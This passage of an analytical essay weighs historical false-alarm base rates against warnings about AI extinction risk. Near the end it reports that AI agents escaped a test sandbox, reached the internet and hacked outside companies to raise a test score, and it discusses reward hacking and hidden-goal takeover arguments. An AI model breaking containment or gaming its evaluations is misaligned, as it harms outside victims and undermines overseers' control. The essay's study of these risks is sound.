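The 88 cases do not show that fewer than 5 percent of all alarms are false, because each was chosen after somebody had already called it a false alarm, often in a book written to make that point. Twenty-eight of the entries cite a report from an organization that campaigns against health scares. A later edition of that report appeared as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). Similarly, if a court reviews 88 prisoners who say they are innocent and frees four, it learns about those prisoners but not about how often trials convict the wrong person.

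The definition of a false positive also keeps the number low. It requires that regulators acted on the alarm and that scientists later became highly confident that the danger did not exist. The claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer doesn't count, because no government acted on it. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count either. Large studies have found no link, and many British parents refused the vaccine because of the scare, but health agencies kept recommending it. An estimate of how often people fear dangers that don't exist should include both cases.

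Adding all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unresolved cases to the four would make 47 of 88, or 53 percent. This is too many, since some of the 11 were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But the gap between 5 and 53 percent shows how much the result depends on the definition of a false alarm.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that people who compile lists of false alarms often include real dangers. The 28 real risks include lung cancer from second-hand smoke and breast cancer from hormone replacement therapy. It makes sense to check some of the entries before trusting a long list of failed warnings.

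Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". They haven't shown this, because they compare two selected lists, and the missed dangers in the European Environment Agency's reports are case studies that the editors chose. When preparing the first report, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable, but that doesn't establish how often needless precaution occurs.

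### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the study was an excellent idea but objected to its verdicts. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues labeled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that, with such criteria, the study could have missed false positives even if there were many.

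A warning can be right that a danger exists and still exaggerate it, and the single label "real risk" doesn't show the difference. Acid rain is an example. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. Hansen and Tickner call it a real risk because a government assessment found damage to some sensitive mountain forests. That is a fair reason to say the danger existed, but the same assessment found no known harm to most forests.

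Hansen and colleagues replied in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgments are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They say they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they remain confident that few were real false positives. This reasonably answers the charge that they misjudged a few cases, but having many cases doesn't help if the criteria are biased in the same direction in all of them.

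Cox is probably right that the study understates the number of false alarms, but at least one of its doubtful verdicts errs in the other direction. It lists mad cow disease and its human form as unresolved, although scientists broadly agree that people caught the disease from infected beef, and it killed more than 170 people in Britain. Many of the 28 risks that the study classifies as real would still count as real under any sensible criteria.

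### Two other counts

A better estimate would start with a list of alarms that weren't chosen for being true or false. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this in a 2004 book about health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took 31 cases from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

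Of the 31 warnings, 58 percent were true, which is far from the idea that warnings nearly always come to nothing. The figure is rough with so few cases, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. All of the cases were also controversies about health, and most of the panics skeptics usually list, such as those over novels and jazz, would not have qualified.

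Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of hype made no difference. This gives some support to the view that warnings about coffee from kings and wine sellers are a poor guide to the warnings of experts. But it is only a tendency. The pancreatic cancer scare, for example, came from Harvard researchers in a leading medical journal.

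A third count had a very different result. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) describes a project that collected 71 past alarms to predict how the alarm over climate change would turn out. Green kept 26 that involved forecasts of human-caused environmental catastrophe, support from experts and calls for strong action. He reports that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate.

Gelman (2013), a statistician, checked the entries he knew about. He had worked for years on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he points out that Green and his co-author Scott Armstrong scored the warning about radon and lung cancer as wrong in direction, as if radon protected people. As Gelman understood it, radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner list the same warning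 as a real risk.

People have tried to count how many past fears were false, but the results depend heavily on who chooses the cases and who judges them. Mazur's count is the most useful of the three because he did not choose the cases himself. It does not support a strong presumption that a new warning is either true or false.

### Why fears fade

Orben (2020), a psychologist at Cambridge, asks in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* why the same fears about children and new media keep coming back. In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Psychologists have since asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

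Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether smartphones harm children. They slowly reach better questions, such as which uses harm which children, but before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

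A fear can also fade because people are distracted by a new one, even if the old fear was correct. In Orben's account, the public stops worrying about a technology because it has found something else to worry about, not because researchers have shown that the technology is harmless. Parents who once feared the radio would now be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones, but this only shows that they fear phones more, and doesn't show whether radio harmed children in 1941.

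Orben does not count how many of the fears were right. She chose her examples because they were panics, and nearly all of them concern children and entertainment. She clearly thinks many of the claims were too simple, but she also expects someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful, if nobody has already.

Orben's advice also differs from that of Grady and Castro, who told lawmakers to wait. She thinks blanket precaution could block useful technologies, but she is just as worried about waiting. She would have experts recommend policies early, while the evidence is still incomplete, and have others monitor the results and correct the policies. She warns that once a technology is part of everyday life, it is difficult and expensive to change, even if the evidence against it is strong.

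## Which past alarms resemble the one about AI?

The warning was true in a little more than half of Mazur's 31 health controversies, but in none of Green's 26 environmental alarms. Anyone who wants a base rate for AI therefore has to decide first what kind of thing AI is, and Alexander's readers suggested four kinds.

| Reference class | What it suggests about AI | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
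| New technologies | Disaster is unlikely, because most became useful tools | People will control AI as they control other tools |
| Predictions of the end of the world | Disaster is very unlikely, because none has come true | The reasons for fearing AI are no better than those behind old prophecies |
| Expert forecasts | Nobody knows, because experts are often wrong | Experts understand AI no better than other things they misjudged |
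| The arrival of a more capable species | Disaster is likely, because less capable species often lost out | AI will have its own aims and compete with people |

The reader who proposed the last class took "new technology" to mean a tool that extends what people can do and stays under their control. People who fear AI expect it to act on goals of its own, so this reader compared its arrival to that of humans. Humans are fond of large wild animals but have still wiped out many of them because they wanted the land for something else. Another reader raised the example of the Neanderthals, who no longer exist.

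Other readers objected that a species can do well beside a more capable one if the two don't compete for the same things, and that anyone who predicts a godlike AI must first show that one is plausible. The first reader answered that AI would only need to be more capable than people, not all-powerful. But animals evolved to compete for food and territory, while engineers train AI to be useful, and it is unclear how much this difference weakens the comparison.

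Alexander had offered disasters that nobody predicted as counterexamples, but one reader pointed out that they support the view that expert forecasts are unreliable, because the experts missed them too. That is true, but it isn't reassuring, because if forecasts are worthless, so is the forecast that AI will be harmless.

The failure of past predictions that the world would end proves little, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. A reader offered a better version of the argument, that humanity has lasted about 250,000 years despite plagues, volcanoes and wars. This is good evidence that volcanoes are unlikely to wipe us out in the next century, because they existed throughout that time, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that nobody had built until recently.

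### Choosing a class

In May 2026 LeCun said there was "nothing qualitatively different" about AI compared with earlier technological revolutions, and called it "just another set of tools" (Angelo 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). He was talking mainly about jobs. Applying his remark to extinction assumes that AI belongs with the earlier technologies whose history is reassuring, which is the point in dispute, and calling AI a new species assumes the opposite.

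Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that AI belongs with ordinary tools and a 20 percent chance that it belongs with more capable species. If you put the risk of disaster at 1 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, your overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or 10.8 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the second case, even though you think it is probably wrong. Refining the 1 percent figure by studying bicycles and railways would therefore hardly change your overall estimate.

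A reference class is a good choice if its members share whatever caused the outcome. Insurers group drivers by age because age affects how often they crash. Railways became safer partly because each crash killed a limited number of people, and engineers could study the wreck and improve the next train. Railways are a good comparison for AI if its failures will also be small enough to learn from, while Neanderthals are a good comparison if AI will pursue its own aims and people won't be able to stop it. We have to examine AI itself to find out whether either condition holds.

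### Warnings from the builders

Another of Alexander's readers noticed that the people who warned about earlier technologies mostly had nothing to do with them, while the people who built those technologies dismissed the warnings. With AI, many of the warnings come from the people building it.

This is unusual, but it has happened before. Szilard worked on the chain reaction and warned about it. In 1974 biologists who had helped develop ways of splicing DNA asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The outbreaks they feared never came, though it is hard to say how much their precautions helped. Thomas Edison knew a great deal about electricity when he campaigned against alternating current as a danger to the public, but he was selling direct current, so his case is closer to that of the beer sellers who attacked coffee.

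In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down, or "deliberately pace", automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a view about extinction.

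The warnings in September were blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two former colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks said senior employees were generally the most concerned.

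The view counter on Coxon's X post passed 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that better-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google, had said similar things since 2023 but reached far fewer people. He suggests that Coxon may have set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of who is right.

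Unlike outsiders, the insiders see models before release and know how well the safety methods work. But the 1,200 signers didn't form their opinions independently. They work together and read the same arguments, and many of them probably joined the companies because they already thought AI would change the world. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment, and outsiders can't check how he reached it.

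### Do insiders gain from alarm?

One reader suggested that many people use an unstated rule of thumb that most threats don't come true when the person describing them gains from being believed. The reader's example was Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man", in which a salesman visits a householder during a thunderstorm and tries to frighten him into buying a lightning rod.

LeCun applies this rule to AI. He told people not to listen to chief executives because, as Angelo quotes him, they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. A warning that a product might take over the world implies that it is powerful. Companies may also want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with.

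In June 2026, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport made a harsher version of this charge in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this kind of publicity from AI companies "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

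The first half of this argument is a serious charge of hypocrisy, but it gives no reason to think the warnings are false. If Ford believed its trucks might catch fire, you would be angry with Ford, but you would also park your truck away from your house. The AI companies would reply that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on. Newport mocks this excuse, and it may be a bad one, but a person can sincerely believe it.

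The motive is also weaker for employees who leave. Coxon quit after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a financial interest because he holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, but a warning that leads to a pause could just as easily reduce their value.

After Coxon resigned, Newport changed his explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says the companies could drop their most dangerous work with almost no effect on expected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If he is right, the alarm is mostly sincere. He still thinks it is mistaken, because he doubts that agents (programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out) can become superintelligent on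 their own.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is the best example of sincere insiders being wrong. Around 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of arms races and of rogue groups using tiny machines as weapons. It wanted a single international body to control development, and expected the technology within about ten years. Many of the people giving these warnings were enthusiasts, like Drexler, and some later turned to worrying about AI. An online commenter who described the episode found the language almost identical to that of AI warnings.

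Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines, because the physics and engineering turned out to be extremely difficult. Grey goo is a much better comparison than coffee because the warnings came from people who had thought hard about the technology and wanted it to succeed, and they still misjudged how soon it would exist.

But nobody found out whether such machines would have been dangerous. Drexler and his colleagues had designs on paper, while the AI researchers who signed the 2026 statement work on systems that millions of people use. Superintelligence could still stall as nanotechnology did. Drexler himself is fairly moderate about AI. He thinks the first very intelligent systems probably won't be agents with goals of their own, so he considers some takeover scenarios overrated.

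### A dataset nobody has built

A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to list past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. For each claim, the researchers would record whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous, and whether those giving the warning were also building it. They would also judge how rigorous the argument was and whether it could have survived criticism at the time.

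Nobody appears to have built this dataset. The 88-case study started from alleged false alarms, and Mazur's list covers health controversies, though he recorded where each warning came from.

A survey of past alarms would be useful, if only to discourage people from comparing Hinton's warnings about AI with a seventeenth-century brewer's complaints about coffee. But it wouldn't produce a reliable base rate for warnings like those about AI. Nuclear weapons, gene splicing and nanotechnology may be most of the cases in which several experts feared that their own field could cause a catastrophe. With so few cases, judging one of them differently would change the rate by many percentage points.

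### Have AI warnings already failed?

Some skeptics say they don't need comparisons with old technologies, because people have been warning about AI for years and nothing has happened. In early 2025 another contributor to the same forum, who takes the risk seriously, asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified.

This is weak evidence, as the writer admitted, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers already agreed. The search did find some embarrassing examples. One policy group had proposed strict rules for models that took at least 10²³ calculations to train, but existing, apparently harmless models had already passed that level. A protest group had reportedly called for the deletion of all models above that size. The writer counted the policy group's proposal as a mistake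 but not a failed prediction, because people can want a safeguard without predicting harm in the coming year.

The writer also looked at older scares and found no serious experts who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained in detail why it wouldn't. AI researchers have no comparable agreement that fears about AI are unfounded.

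The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Programmers spent years fixing it, which may be why so little went wrong. But one of Alexander's readers remembered that many small businesses did nothing to prepare, and was still puzzled that they had so little trouble.

In a later post on the subject, Alexander tells a story about an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which. Similarly, successively larger AI models can prove harmless before one causes the harm that people warned about.

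His readers asked when, if every failure is excused, the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. One of them worked through an example. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, and think each day equally likely. If it doesn't happen on the first day, your confidence should barely change. But after 990 days without it, only 0.99 of the original 99 percentage points is left, for the last 10 days. That is about the same as the 1 percent you gave to its never happening, so the odds are now about even.

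Years without a disaster count against a warning, but how much depends on when the person giving it expected the disaster. People who warn about AI should therefore say roughly when they would abandon the warning. The forum writer did, conceding that it would be fair to say they had cried wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years.

### What a false alarm costs

Even if most warnings are false, it can make sense to act on them. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, explains this with the story of the shepherd boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering a false alarm, it is worth answering any warning with at least a 1 percent chance of being true, even if that means answering 99 false alarms to stop one real attack.

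Suppose again that 95 of 1,615 alarms are true, and that answering any alarm means a loss of 1, while ignoring a true one means a loss of 100. Answering them all loses 1,615, and ignoring them all loses 95 × 100, or 9,500. Someone who ignores every alarm is usually right, but loses nearly six times as much as someone who answers them all.

This assumes that answering an alarm prevents the disaster. If it prevented only one disaster in ten, answering every alarm would prevent 950 units of harm but cause 1,615, and ignoring them would be better. One of Grace's readers also objected that the harms differ from person to person. The wolf may be 100 times as bad as an alarm for the shepherd but only ten times as bad for his neighbors, who have to climb the hill. After twenty false alarms they stay at home, so nobody helps when the wolf comes.

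Acting on the alarm about AI may also do great harm. Some of Alexander's readers thought that advanced AI could cure cancer and delay aging, so many people might die because of a long pause. Others feared that only an oppressive world government could enforce a pause. Requiring companies to test their models has far smaller downsides, so a much lower probability of disaster is enough to justify it.

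His readers also argued about who bears the burden of proof. One considered asking people who fear AI to show that disaster is more likely than not, as in a British civil trial, but was uncomfortable with carrying on as normal if there were a 49 percent chance they were right. Another would have accepted proof of a 5 percent chance, but said he had seen only conjecture. A third replied that people who say AI is safe are making a claim too. The civil standard is clearly too high for a danger this large, since people buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably never burn down. But the complaint about conjecture is fair, because "at least 1 percent" is also a claim that needs support.

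Several readers thought the argument for worrying about AI was a Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to do unimaginably large harm if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if the threatened harm is large enough, the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet even when the probability is tiny. Anyone could rob you this way, so something must be wrong with the calculation. Others answered that a chance of 1 percent or more isn't tiny. People insure against smaller risks, and astronomers track asteroids that are far less likely to hit us.

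The skeptics' best point was their reply that asteroids have hit the Earth before, so we can estimate how often they do, whereas nobody has a comparable basis for the 1 percent. The comparison with the mugger fails if the probability really is 10 percent, but it holds if someone made up the 10 percent because extinction is frightening.

### Evidence about AI itself

We now have some direct evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced similar break-ins about a week later, and both AI companies paused some tests, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*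 reports.

The break-ins fit the worry that a capable system will break rules that block its goal, but they are much less serious than an attempt to harm people. Newport stresses that these agents had hacking tools and few safety checks, and ran for long stretches without supervision. He also notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no serious incidents.

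AI has not stalled in the way that nanotechnology, the source of the grey goo alarm, did. According to Axios, people inside the AI companies say that the technology keeps improving faster than they thought possible. That is evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but it doesn't settle whether AI will hurt anyone.

In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, published the most detailed case against the alarm, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They have a financial interest in the answer, but as with the insiders, that doesn't make them wrong. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by present methods will develop alien goals and kill us in pursuing them.

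They mainly object that this theory makes no predictions that anyone can test on existing models. Under the theory, misbehavior reveals a model's alien goals, while good behavior may be a pretense. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. That is possible, but you would eat the cookies unless you had a particular reason to believe it.

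Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that we will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. They expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, giving developers time to find and fix problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The risks they find most plausible are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score.

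The break-ins of 2026 look a lot like reward hacking, but with real victims. They partly support Barnett and colleagues, since the companies noticed the problem and responded before anything worse happened. But after years of such fixes, more capable models did something more serious than cheating on a coding task. One person who replied to the essay argued that some dangerous behavior won't appear until models are very capable, so good behavior in today's models proves little. That may be true, but it is also the kind of claim the essay criticizes, because nothing we could observe now would count against it.

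Evidence like this should gradually replace the base rate, but so far it isn't strong enough to make the two sides agree. Suppose the break-ins are four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who classed AI with ordinary tools and put the chance of danger at 1 percent should now put it at about 4 percent, and someone who classed it with more capable species and started at 50 percent should now be at 80. Bringing them closer would take results that one of them confidently expects and the other doesn't. The most useful test is probably whether a fix that works on one generation of models still works on the next, much more capable one.
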